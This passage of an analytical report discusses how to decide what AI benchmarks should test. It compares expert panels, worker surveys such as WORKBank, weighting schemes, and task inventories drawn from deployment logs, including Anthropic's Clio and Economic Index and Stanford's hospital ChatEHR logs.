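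Showing panellists other groups' ratings can also change which items they consider important. Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues (2013), in *Core outcome set development*, randomly assigned patients and health professionals to see either their own group's ratings or both groups' ratings before a second round on oesophageal cancer surgery. Professionals who saw both sets rated 21 of the 67 items as important, compared with 16 for those who saw only their colleagues' ratings. Patients who saw both sets rated 18 items as important, compared with 20 for those who saw only other patients' ratings. The differences in average ratings were small, but they changed the list because items were selected using a fixed threshold. The experiment can't show whether professionals had learned something from patients or were conforming to them.

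### Where workers and AI experts disagree

WORKBank, a Stanford University database, pairs workers' views with those of AI specialists. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) had 1,500 American workers from 104 occupations rate 844 computer-based tasks from O\*NET between January and May 2025. They recruited the workers through LinkedIn and two websites for paid online work, Prolific and Upwork. Before rating the tasks, workers talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview, confirmed that they knew each task, and considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing work.

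They then answered two questions on five-point scales. One asked how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them completely. The other asked how much collaboration between person and AI the task would need, from none (the AI works alone) to essential (the AI needs continuous human involvement). Separately, 52 AI researchers and engineers judged how far current systems could automate each task and how much human involvement it required. At least two of them rated each task.

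Combining workers' wishes with the specialists' ratings of capability divides the tasks into four groups:

| | AI specialists rate capability high | AI specialists rate capability low |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' desire for automation is high | 43.1% of tasks | 12.7% |
| Workers' desire for automation is low | 31.6% | 12.6% |

Ratings of what AI can do were only weakly correlated (0.17) with ratings of what workers want it to do. An evaluator who asked only AI specialists which tasks were ready for testing would therefore include many that workers don't want automated. In the arts, design and media, workers were positive about automating only 17.1% of tasks, and some said they would use AI to organise their work but not to create its content.

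Workers and specialists chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than specialists for 47.5% and a lower level for about a quarter. Editors were the only occupation whose members mostly considered human involvement essential. The specialists gave that rating mainly to the work of mathematicians and aerospace engineers, and thought AI could do most of computer programmers' tasks alone.

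Shao and colleagues describe the workers' answers as how much involvement they want. But the researchers asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is partly a question of fact. Workers may have known about difficulties that the specialists overlooked, or underestimated what the software could do. The study can't separate these explanations from a preference for keeping control.

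Ratings of individual tasks are also less reliable than the size of the survey suggests. After allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues found that differences between tasks accounted for about 5% of the variation in desire for automation. The average participant rated about four tasks, so the 1,500 workers supplied roughly seven ratings for each of the 844. If one rating has a reliability of 0.05, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of seven a reliability of:

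7 × 0.05 / (1 + 6 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

A different seven workers could easily have put a task in a different group. Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 238 tasks on which workers agreed most and whose averages were furthest from the overall mean, and the share of tasks in each group hardly changed. This is some reassurance about the overall shares, but selecting tasks this way makes the signal look stronger, and it doesn't make the ratings of the other 606 tasks more reliable. An evaluator could use WORKBank more confidently to compare broad sectors than to choose particular tasks.

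The specialists' ratings also describe AI as it was in early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. WORKBank includes the views of workers and AI specialists, but not those of the clients, patients or readers who depend on the work.

### What wages, employment and harm assume

Suppose an evaluator has 100 test items to divide between medical secretaries and lawyers. The country has 800,000 medical secretaries, who earn an average of $45,000, and 700,000 lawyers, who earn an average of $180,000. Each year, secretaries' mistakes, such as failing to pass on an urgent message, lead to 100 deaths. Lawyers' mistakes cause 900 people to lose their homes. With these invented figures, the split depends on whether the evaluator goes by the number of workers, their pay or the harm their mistakes cause.

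| Criterion | Items for medical secretaries | Items for lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages ($36 billion and $126 billion) | 22 | 78 |
| Employment | 53 | 47 |
| Harm, if a death counts the same as a lost home | 10 | 90 |
| Harm, if a death counts as 20 lost homes | 69 | 31 |

Weighting by wages makes one lawyer count as much as four secretaries. This is reasonable for estimating how much paid work AI could do, because wages measure what employers spend on that work. Weighting by employment counts every worker equally, which suits a question about how many people's jobs might change. Neither criterion considers the people affected by the work. For example, GDPval's use of total wages would give no extra weight to an occupation in which mistakes can kill people.

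Harm does take account of them, but using it requires deciding how to compare different harms. In this example, the two occupations get equal shares if one death counts as much as nine lost homes. Doctors, lawyers and statisticians could improve the estimates of 100 deaths and 900 lost homes, but they can't determine from their expertise whether one death should count as much as 1, 9 or 20 lost homes.

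Choosing the purpose of a test is itself a judgment about what matters. Wages are the right weights for estimating the effect on the wage bill, but someone first has to decide to study the wage bill instead of the danger to patients. If systems rank in the same order under every criterion, disagreement about which criterion to use has little practical effect on the choice between them.

### Whether affected people should decide

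People who depend on the work know things that professionals don't, such as how they describe their own symptoms and which instructions they can't follow. Fairness also gives them a claim to a say in what is covered, since they will be harmed by the system's mistakes. They can also disagree with one another. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) discusses a study in which men rated the same AI responses as less toxic than women did. If a benchmark gives each response a single label, that label has to reflect somebody's view of harm, and a majority vote can erase the view of the people most exposed to it.

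The argument for leaving the decision to those who know the work is that nobody can sensibly rate a task they have never seen. Patients don't watch a pharmacist check a prescription for interactions, so a low rating from them would be weak evidence that the task is unimportant. The patients who volunteer may also be unusual. Barrington, Young and Williamson (2021), in *Patient participation in Delphi surveys to develop core outcome sets*, found that studies reported little about their participants and seldom translated surveys into local languages. *A protocol for the development and piloting of quality measures* also warns that professionals may dominate a panel they share with patients.

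A practical objection to involving communities is the resources it requires. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes how researchers worked with three communities to design criteria for judging images of their culture. The researchers acknowledge a tension between participation and scale, and automating the use of such criteria remains an open problem. A developer could hardly repeat this design process for every group that a general-purpose model might affect.

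The objection about knowledge is sound, but it only shows that patients shouldn't rate every task. Pharmacists can report how often they check for interactions, and senior pharmacists can estimate how often a missed one leads to internal bleeding. Patients can then judge how bad that outcome is compared with, say, a week of avoidable pain. Dividing the questions uses each group's knowledge and leaves the value judgment to the people who would suffer the harm. Asking the groups separately also makes it harder for one to dominate another.

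Affected people also need to see how evaluators interpret their answers. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) points out that existing studies don't let people turn their own ideas of fairness into measurable criteria, so researchers may misinterpret those ideas. In the pharmacy test, patients could read the finished items and say whether these capture the problem they had described.

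*A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) proposes a stronger form of participation, in which every overall score comes with at least one evaluation where affected communities decide what counts as evidence and success. This would avoid the problem in the neonatal study, where parents' priorities needed the support of every other group. Developers could afford these evaluations if they ran them only for the uses with the greatest potential for harm.

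### When the developer chooses the experts and the tasks

A developer that pays for an evaluation often sells one of the systems being compared. It can influence the result through the choice of tasks even if every item is fair and every score is accurate. Suppose two systems each succeed on 70% of a field's 40 tasks. System A succeeds on 90% of the 20 writing tasks and 50% of the 20 planning tasks, and System B's rates are the reverse. On a test with 15 writing tasks and 5 planning tasks, A scores 80% and B scores 60%.

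A's developer may not have intended this. If it recruited experts from among its own customers, they might sincerely regard writing as the more typical work because they use the system for it. Hutchings and Raine also found that people subject to performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. Developers may likewise find more faults in tasks that their systems fail, and so remove more of those tasks.

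OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations, task writers and reviewers. A competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, still ranked ahead of OpenAI's own in the benchmark's first results, which is good evidence against simple favouritism. A bias that benefits all developers would be harder to detect. Leaving out physical work and contact with people, for example, could make every language model look closer to replacing a professional than it is.

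Workers have interests too, since someone who fears replacement has a reason to give high ratings to tasks that AI does badly. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that concerns about job security may have kept some workers from answering honestly. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave few people who know the work. A mixed panel is a better safeguard, as long as no group with a shared interest can decide the outcome alone. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes how RAND's nine-member medical panels combine five academics with four practising clinicians so that no specialty dominates.

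Developers can also fund an evaluation while giving up some control over it. Carpenter and colleagues' funding agreement guaranteed their independence in designing the study, interpreting the data and publishing the results. An AI developer could accept the same terms and have the outside team publish its full list of candidate tasks before testing any model. Readers could then see which tasks were later dropped and ask why.

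A standards body can share control among more people. By 2011, 46 patients with seven conditions had taken part in OMERACT alongside professionals. The patients needed information, training and support to contribute fully, and it remained difficult to involve them in the working groups that meet between conferences. An industry body that produces AI benchmarks, such as MLCommons, would face the same problem if its working groups selected most of the tasks. A patient invited only to approve a nearly finished list would join too late to add what it had missed.

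### Recording who chose the content and what they assumed

Even a well-balanced panel makes assumptions that readers need to know about. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses a randomised trial of medical advice to show how much these assumptions can matter. Language models identified the correct condition in 95% of cases when doctors had written the questions, but in far fewer when ordinary people used the models.

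| Conditions | Correct | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write a single, complete question | 95% | |
| Patients write a single question | 83% | −12 points |
| Patients hold a conversation with the model | 64% | −19 points |
| Real users reach their own conclusion with the model's help | 34% | −30 points |

Raman and colleagues call the first two drops failures of task assumptions, which a benchmark could correct by using realistic conversations. They attribute the remaining 30 points to outcome assumptions, such as that people will act on a correct answer. No benchmark can test those without observing what people do. The individual figures depend partly on the order in which one changes the conditions, and they come from a single trial.

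The 12-point drop is direct evidence that it matters who writes a test. Seven doctors with an average of 24 years' experience had written and reviewed the original questions. Adding more doctors would not have made the questions resemble patients' questions, because the difference came from having doctors rather than patients ask them.

To make such choices visible, Raman and colleagues propose BenchmarkCards, short forms that a benchmark's designers publish with it. The six questions on the card for this test cover its intended use, who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the necessary information, whether there is a conversation, whether the model's answer counts as the final decision and what outcome the test measures. A hospital or company then notes which assumptions hold in its own setting. For patients seeking advice, four of the five assumptions on the card fail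 and the fifth holds only partly. Raman and colleagues suggest that conferences require a card with each benchmark submitted.

The six questions are a good start, but they cover only who wrote the examples, not who decided what the examples should be about. A developer could truthfully report a team of experienced doctors even if it had chosen the medical conditions itself and dropped the ones its model handled badly. A fuller card would also list who wrote the first list of tasks, how many people from each group completed the ratings, the consensus rule and weights, which tasks were removed and why, and who paid. For MedHELM, it would show that only clinicians, nearly all of them at one university, had reviewed the list.

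## Task inventories drawn from deployment logs

An evaluator with a deployment log can count users' requests instead of asking people which tasks matter. Turning a log into a task inventory still requires choices, such as which conversations to sample, how to label each request and which rare requests to leave out. AI companies make most of these choices because they hold the logs.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail an Anthropic system in which the company's AI model, Claude, reads conversations and analysts see only descriptions of groups of conversations and the size of each group. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and uses it for the Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people bring to Claude.

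### From conversations to a list of tasks

The first Economic Index paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), sampled 1 million conversations from one week in December 2024. All of them came from individuals using the free or Pro version of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

Claude then answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Tamkin and colleagues give examples from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI systems. In one, a user asks how to make a father character for a modified version of Minecraft, and Clio summarizes the request in one sentence.

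Next, software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups summaries with similar embeddings. Claude reads some of the summaries in each group, writes a title and description for the group, and arranges the groups under broader headings. The Minecraft request falls in a group about video game development.

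Clio protects privacy at four points. The summaries omit private details, the system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, the group descriptions also omit private details, and a model removes any description that still contains them. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

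This protection reduces coverage because the Economic Index leaves out any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. In a sample of 1 million conversations, a task that comes up less than once in about 67,000 will usually be left out, even if a mistake in it would be very dangerous.

Researchers continue to look for ways to extract private information from this kind of output, which is the subject of *CLIOPATRA* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published groups. They identified no users but linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, which will remove more of the rare tasks.

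To connect conversations with jobs, an evaluator needs fixed categories rather than free-form groups. Handa and colleagues used O\*NET's task statements, but the full list was too long for Claude to read at once, so they arranged it as a tree with 12 broad categories, 474 narrower ones and 19,530 task statements. A small model first judged whether each conversation "possibly" involved an occupational task. If so, Claude chose the best category at each level until it reached a single statement. When several occupations shared a task, each received an equal part of its conversations.

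Free groups can reveal uses that O\*NET doesn't list, such as having Claude run a fantasy role-playing game. But two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, so a change in a group's size may not reflect a change in use. O\*NET's categories stay the same from one sample to the next, but new kinds of work have to be forced into existing task statements. In its guidance, Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is and free groups for exploring what each category contains. This is sensible advice for test designers too, since they need both stable weights and examples.

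### How often the labels are wrong

Both teams checked their results. The first three rows below come from Tamkin and colleagues, and the last three from Handa and colleagues.

| What the team checked | Size of check | Correct or acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | 200 conversations | 96% |
| Assignment of conversations to groups | 5,904 assignments | About 97% |
| Recovery of known topics in invented conversations | 19,476 conversations | 94% |
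| Broad category in the O\*NET tree | 150 conversations | 95.3% |
| Narrower category | 150 conversations | 91.3% |
| Single O\*NET task statement | 150 conversations | 86% |

The last figure matters most for choosing test content and is also the least certain. With 150 conversations, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 92%. As in the audit of 43 agent benchmarks, the figure may be too high because the reviewers only judged labels that the model had already chosen. The conversations they reviewed may also differ from ordinary ones, because users had left feedback on them. In the test with invented conversations, Claude wrote the conversations that it later sorted, so they may have been easier to classify than real ones.

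Errors of this size have little effect on estimates for common tasks, but, as in the benchmark audit, they can fill rare categories that should be empty. If all 1 million conversations had received a task label, a 14% error rate would produce 140,000 wrong labels. If these were spread evenly over 19,530 statements, each would gain about seven conversations, fewer than the minimum of 15. But if they clustered on 5,000 statements, each of those would gain 28, enough to put a task that nobody had requested into the inventory.

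Some conversations contain several tasks, but each conversation goes into only one group. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations in May 2026 covered more than one topic. The one-group limit may not affect the overall findings much, since Handa and colleagues got similar results when they allowed up to three tasks per conversation.

The wording of the question can cause larger errors. If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one even when the conversation contains no evidence for it, so Anthropic advises researchers to include an option such as "not applicable". Labels can also describe the model's habits instead of the user's needs. In the first Economic Index, active listening was the second most common skill, probably because Claude tends to rephrase what people write and ask clarifying questions.

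Such mistakes are hard to find because the researchers can't read the conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams design their own studies of Claude's logs. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the original text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations. Anthropic removed one set of results from a University of Oxford study because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced such categories. Checking questions on public data is therefore useful, but it doesn't replace having people read a sample of the log that the inventory describes.

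### How the mix of tasks changes

In the first Economic Index, computing and mathematical tasks made up 37.2% of conversations, and arts, design and media came second with 10.3%. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only about 4%.

Anthropic (2026) found over 3,000 different work tasks in conversations from November 2025, about 16% of the task statements in O\*NET. The ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of conversations, and for 19% when Anthropic repeated the analysis in February 2026.

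| Share of Claude.ai conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten commonest tasks | 24% | 19% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Work (the remainder) | 46% | 46% |

Personal use grew by as much as coursework shrank, so work's share of conversations did not change if these three purposes cover them all. The shift happened partly because some students were on holiday during the February sample and partly because many casual users had recently joined. An evaluator who weighted tasks by their share of the whole log would give homework much less weight in February than in November, although students may have needed just as much help.

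Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to the API, through which other software uses Claude. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai but rose by 14% in the API. Someone who looked only at Claude.ai could wrongly conclude that people were losing interest in coding with AI. The API figures are distorted too, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into small requests and the classifier labels each one as a separate task, so the count depends partly on how the software works.

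The list of tasks changed less than the tasks' shares did. Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, and the proportion of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks stayed at about 49%. This figure is cumulative, so it would not fall if people stopped using Claude for a task. Even so, these results suggest that test designers could keep much of their task list between editions and update the weights.

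In June 2026, Anthropic replaced its week-long samples with continuous sampling, which showed how much the timing of a sample matters. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An evaluation that weights tasks by a few days of logs could therefore reflect most of the year's use accurately but still give tax advice far too much or too little weight.

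The June report also labels what Claude produced in each conversation. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). These labels help test authors because many O\*NET statements don't specify a finished product. The report also found that the same product can come from very different work. A blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of exchange in chat but a single instruction from a person in Claude Code, so a realistic test of writing would need to include both ways of working.

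Chat logs capture a shrinking share of what people do with AI. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it. The June report was still the latest general edition in mid-November, and the index was last updated on June 26, according to its page on Anthropic's website. Newer evidence comes from studies of particular groups, especially scientists.

### Why companies' figures are hard to compare

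Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all published studies of scientists' use of AI in autumn 2026. Google's *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) analysed interactions with Gemini. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied academics using ChatGPT. The results of Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) appear in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) and a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026).

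| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People using Gemini | 1,819 scientists on a plan for academic researchers | People on personal plans whose sessions involved research |
| Unit | 15 million interactions | Over half a million messages | 207,049 sessions |
| Main uses | General analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts | Reading and writing (over half of the average scientist's messages) | Data analysis (33.7%) and writing (32.0%) in Claude, excluding Claude Code |

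OpenAI and Anthropic used different task categories and sampled different users, so their results don't show that scientists use ChatGPT for reading and Claude for analysis. A request to explain the results in a published paper could count as reading under one scheme and analysis under the other. OpenAI studied people enrolled in a plan for academics, while Anthropic identified research from the content of sessions, so its sample could include students or amateurs.

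The unit alone can reverse a result. Imagine three scientists who use AI for only two activities:

| | Data analysis | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 sessions, 60 messages | None |
| Ben | None | 6 sessions, 30 messages |
| Cleo | 1 session, 5 messages | 1 session, 5 messages |
| **Share of all sessions** | **30%** | **70%** |
| **Share of all messages** | **65%** | **35%** |
| **Average of each person's share of messages** | **50%** | **50%** |

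In the same log, writing is the main activity by sessions, data analysis is the main activity by messages, and the two are equal if each scientist counts equally. The choice of what to count may matter less in practice. Handa and colleagues found that counting accounts instead of conversations hardly changed the shares of broad occupational categories, though they did not report message counts.

Applying the same method to several logs removes some of these differences. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Coding was common in both, as it was on Claude.ai, but WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for an image generator, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contained more attempts to test what models would do. Because the method was the same, these contrasts are better evidence of real differences between users than a comparison of the three companies'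 studies of scientists. Companies could make their own logs comparable by agreeing on a set of categories and publishing counts by session, message and user.

### What a log cannot show

A deployment log contains no requests for tasks that nobody tried, and too few requests to reflect the need for tasks that people tried and gave up on. Suppose 100 accountants each want help with ten emails and ten reconciliations (checks that two sets of accounts agree) a month. The AI system writes good emails, but its reconciliations are unreliable. In the first month, each accountant requests ten emails and one reconciliation, then does the other nine reconciliations by hand. Reconciliations make up half of the help they want but only 100 of the 1,100 requests, or 9%. The second month's log contains no reconciliations because the accountants have stopped asking for them.

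People may also stop using the system. In Anthropic's February data, people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points when comparing people who brought the same kind of task. The longer-standing users may have learned to write better requests. But people who got poor results may also have left, and Anthropic acknowledges that its data do not include them.

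A company's logs also omit work done with other companies' systems. If a designer used Claude to write a proposal and a rival product to make the pictures, Claude's log would include only the writing. The Economic Index's Claude.ai data also excludes business accounts, so it may be a poor guide to the tasks that employers organise and pay for.

The number of conversations does not measure their value. Anthropic's June report estimates value from the wages of the occupation that typically performs a task, and compares it with the amount of text Claude processes and generates. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks involve only about a twentieth as much text. A short question about a dose can matter more than a long statistical analysis. Counts of conversations or words don't capture this, so evaluators need a separate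 judgment of the harm a wrong answer could do.

Finally, a request may resemble professional work without being part of anyone's job. Planning one's own meals can count as a dietitian's task, and the Minecraft request could count as a game developer's. Handa and colleagues screened out conversations with no possible link to an occupation, but 23% of the rest were still not for work. They kept these because most still matched an occupational task in a meaningful way. That is reasonable for studying how people use AI in place of professional help, but less suitable for a test of professional work because, as they point out, someone who asks how to make a basic omelette is not showing culinary expertise.

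Labelling each conversation by purpose helps an evaluator separate business plans from holiday itineraries. In the June report, 44% of conversations that produced a plan or strategy were for work and 49% were personal. But the occupation attached to a task still does not identify the user's job. Managers made up 23% of the people in a survey that Anthropic linked to its logs, while management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers apparently use Claude mostly for other tasks, such as writing or analysis.

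Asking users can add information that a log lacks. The roughly 9,700 respondents to the same survey reported that AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic had observed it doing in their occupations. They were unusually active users and may have overestimated that share, so their answers don't settle how much AI can do. But the answers are a reason not to treat a task's absence from the log as evidence that AI can't do it.

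### Whether logs favour what AI already does well

The most serious objection to building a test from logs is that it is circular. People bring an AI system the tasks it does well, the test's authors copy those tasks, and the system then gets a high score. Suppose the accountants' system succeeds on 95% of emails and 20% of reconciliations. Its score depends on which requests set the weights:

| Source of the weights | Emails | Reconciliations | Score |
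|---|---|---|---|
| Help the accountants want | 50% | 50% | 57.5% |
| First month's log | 91% | 9% | 88% |
| Second month's log | 100% | 0% | 95% |

The score rises by 7 points between the first and second months, even though the system has not improved, because users have stopped asking it to do the tasks it does badly.

Anthropic's study of scientists provides some evidence that real usage follows this pattern. Data analysis took up an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time but accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions. The researchers surveyed considered generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results than analysis, yet used Claude less for both. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly reports that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they consider hardest.

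The study also ranked research tasks by how well AI could in theory perform them. AI use for tasks in the top fifth was two to four times what the time researchers spend on them would predict, according to the Korean summary, while tasks in the bottom fifth had almost no use. This supports the objection, but less strongly than it first appears. A language model estimated the capabilities, so the ranking may reflect that model's errors. The bottom fifth also included most physical tasks, which a chat system cannot carry out. A stronger test would compare use with measured success on desk work alone.

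Usage can also follow the strengths of a particular model. Handa and colleagues found that people used Claude 3 Opus relatively more for creative and educational work, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet relatively more for coding. A test based on one model's log could therefore favour that model, even if its developer sampled the conversations honestly. Pooling logs from several companies would reduce this advantage, but the pooled logs would still lack tasks that all their models do badly.

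The best reply to the objection is that logs show what users depend on now. If an update makes a system worse at a task that millions of people use it for, those people will be worse off even if experts consider the task trivial. The tasks are not all trivial, either. A Stanford University team, one of the three that studied Claude's logs in 2026, found that over half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. Claude itself classified the tasks, so the exact share is uncertain, but people clearly use it for more than low-stakes work.

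This reply justifies using logs to test how well a system serves its current users, but not using the score to estimate how much of a profession's work the system could do. The accountants' reconciliations are part of that work whether or not anyone asks the system to do them.

Evaluators can make a log-based test less circular by including extra items from conversations that show signs of failure, such as those in which users repeated a request, corrected the system several times or left without a usable answer. They could also keep tasks from earlier logs, so that a task stays in the test after people give up on it. A short survey could ask users what they have stopped bringing to the system. In the accountants' case, any of these steps would put reconciliations back into the test.

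## Where expert task lists and deployment logs differ

Evaluators can compare an expert task list with a deployment log to find tasks the experts left out and listed tasks that users don't bring to an AI system. Medicine allows an unusually close comparison, because Stanford University researchers helped write an expert list, built an AI system for their own hospitals and then analysed what its users asked for.

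### An expert list and a log from the same hospital

MedHELM's list has 121 medical tasks, which 29 clinicians helped to revise. Some of MedHELM's researchers also worked on ChatEHR, which lets hospital staff ask questions about a patient's electronic record. A user opens ChatEHR inside the record, chooses which dates and types of document to include, and enters a request. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that the hospital offered ChatEHR to about 7,000 doctors and other senior practitioners in September 2025. By the start of December, staff had held 16,427 conversations with it.

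Using a method similar to Clio's, the researchers had GPT-4.1 briefly describe each request and grouped the descriptions into 849 kinds of task. Summaries made up 30.3% of requests. Another 27.6% involved looking for specific information in the record, such as whether a patient had recently had chemotherapy. Ten of the twenty most common tasks matched tasks on the expert list.

That overlap of one half is uncertain. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the 121 tasks and told it to use a task's exact wording wherever one matched, which may have raised the overlap. They also told it to write a new description if the match was not exact, which would have lowered it. Two clinicians who checked 100 requests agreed with the assigned task 73.5% of the time on average.

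The most common task, "summarize patient clinical history", is not among the 121. The closest entries, "create synopses of clinical documents" and "synthesize problems from internal and external records", arguably cover it, but summarising one document is much easier than summarising years of records from several hospitals, where the system has to decide what matters and put events in order. An automated check found that ChatEHR summaries contained an average of 2.33 claims that the record did not support. In an earlier pilot, such errors mostly concerned the order of events, numbers such as test results, who had done what, and the overall plan of care. A benchmark that used only short documents would miss many of these errors.

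Shah and colleagues used MedHELM's results to help choose ChatEHR's models, but judged that benchmarks were not enough to monitor open-ended use, because no set of benchmarks can anticipate everything people will ask. For a fixed task, such as finding patients who could move to another unit, they build a test set with clinicians' answers and rerun it whenever the model changes. For open-ended chat, they use the log to identify common tasks and measure errors on those. This approach is sensible, although a neglected task appears in the log only after staff have started relying on the system for it.

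An inventory based on the chat log would also miss much of what ChatEHR does. According to Shah Lab's web page *ChatEHR*, 60% of the system's usage comes through a software connection that automates routine work, such as checking records for infections after surgery, so nobody types a request for each check.

The expert list and the deployment log differ more at Stanford's children's hospital, where most users of a similar chat tool were not doctors. Black, Haberkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center*, classified 30,503 chats from April 2024 to February 2025 and compared the categories with MedHELM's list. Of the users whose role was known, 98% were non-clinicians, a group that included managers, office staff and some nurses.

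| Use | Share of chats | On the list of 121 tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing emails and documents | 53.9% | No |
| Summarising or reworking a text | 9.1% | No |
| Brainstorming | 6.7% | No |
| General information | 6.1% | Yes |
| Medical knowledge | 5.9% | Yes |
| Technical support | 4.4% | No |
| Messages to patients | 3.5% | Yes |
| Coding | 2.6% | No |

The five uses missing from the experts' list account for 76.7% of the chats. This figure probably exaggerates what the experts overlooked, because "writing emails and documents" describes a form of output, while most entries on the list describe a purpose. For example, a letter to an insurance company is a document, but it also fits "correspond with insurers", which is on the list. One of the researchers did the matching by hand, and someone else might have matched more of the emails to existing tasks.

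Technical support and coding have no obvious counterpart on the list because MedHELM's survey included only clinicians, who had little reason to think of an office worker's software problems. Black and colleagues propose adding all five uses to the list. Whether to add them depends on the target domain. General emails, for example, are needed in a test of an assistant for all hospital staff but not in a test of medical work.

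### How the tool shapes the log

An earlier study of hospital chats found few requests for work that researchers had considered promising. *Real-World Usage Patterns of Large Language Models in Healthcare* covers 25,173 interactions by 3,913 people at an academic medical centre between December 2023 and May 2024. Professional writing made up 23.9%, note-taking 1.3% and billing 0.35%.

The frequencies of tasks in practice had a correlation of 0.75 with their frequencies in the research literature. This compares use with published research rather than an expert panel's views, so it cannot show how far users and experts agree on what matters. Researchers may study a task because data are available or because it makes an interesting paper. The correlation also leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.75²), so the frequencies of particular tasks can still differ greatly. Writing support,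 for example, was common in practice but rare in research. The staff used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models, so they might ask for different things today.

Another limitation of the hospital's tool, according to Shah and colleagues, was that staff had to copy text from the patient's record into a separate website. This discouraged them from using the tool for tasks that needed a long medical history. Logs from other medical tools suggest that access to records makes a large difference.

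In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report on a public website of the same name, where clinicians type a question, read answers from two models and pick the better one. About a third of the queries concerned medical knowledge, which exams test, another third concerned treatment, and about a fifth concerned particular cases. They take this as evidence that exam-style benchmarks miss most of what clinicians ask. This is reasonable, but the shares do not describe clinicians' use of AI in general. The site asks users not to enter identifiable patient information, so it would receive few if any requests to summarise a record. Its 357 users had also come to compare models and may have chosen questions for that purpose.

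In *Physician Use of Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues analysed 106,942 queries that 989 doctors, mostly in China, sent through a website in 2023 and 2024. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) describe an assistant that runs inside the patient record at a Brussels hospital. They had first held workshops, where doctors most often asked for easier access to information.

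| Tool | How it gets patient information | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's separate chat website, 2023–24 | Users paste it in | Professional writing 23.9%, medical knowledge 12.5% |
| Website for doctors, mostly in China, 2023–24 | Users type it in | Medical research 60.2%, clinical practice 12.3% |
| MedArena, 2025 | Users are asked to leave out identifiable details | Medical knowledge and treatment, about a third each |
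| ChatEHR, 2025 | It loads the record | Summaries 30.3%, searching the record 27.6% |
| Brussels assistant, 2025 | It loads the record | Finding information 36.8%, summaries 26.5%, writing notes 20.7% |

People used the two tools that could read the record mainly to find and summarise information in it, and used the others mainly for writing, research and general questions. The table is not a controlled comparison, because the users, categories and models all differed. But the pattern is what one would expect if staff bring an AI system only tasks for which it already has the information. A test based on the log of Stanford's separate website would have given little weight to the task that became most common in ChatEHR.

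In Qiu and colleagues' data from a single website, clinical questions made up 26.4% of queries from phones but only 10.7% of those from computers. Doctors may have used their phones on the ward and their computers for research, or the two devices may have attracted different doctors.

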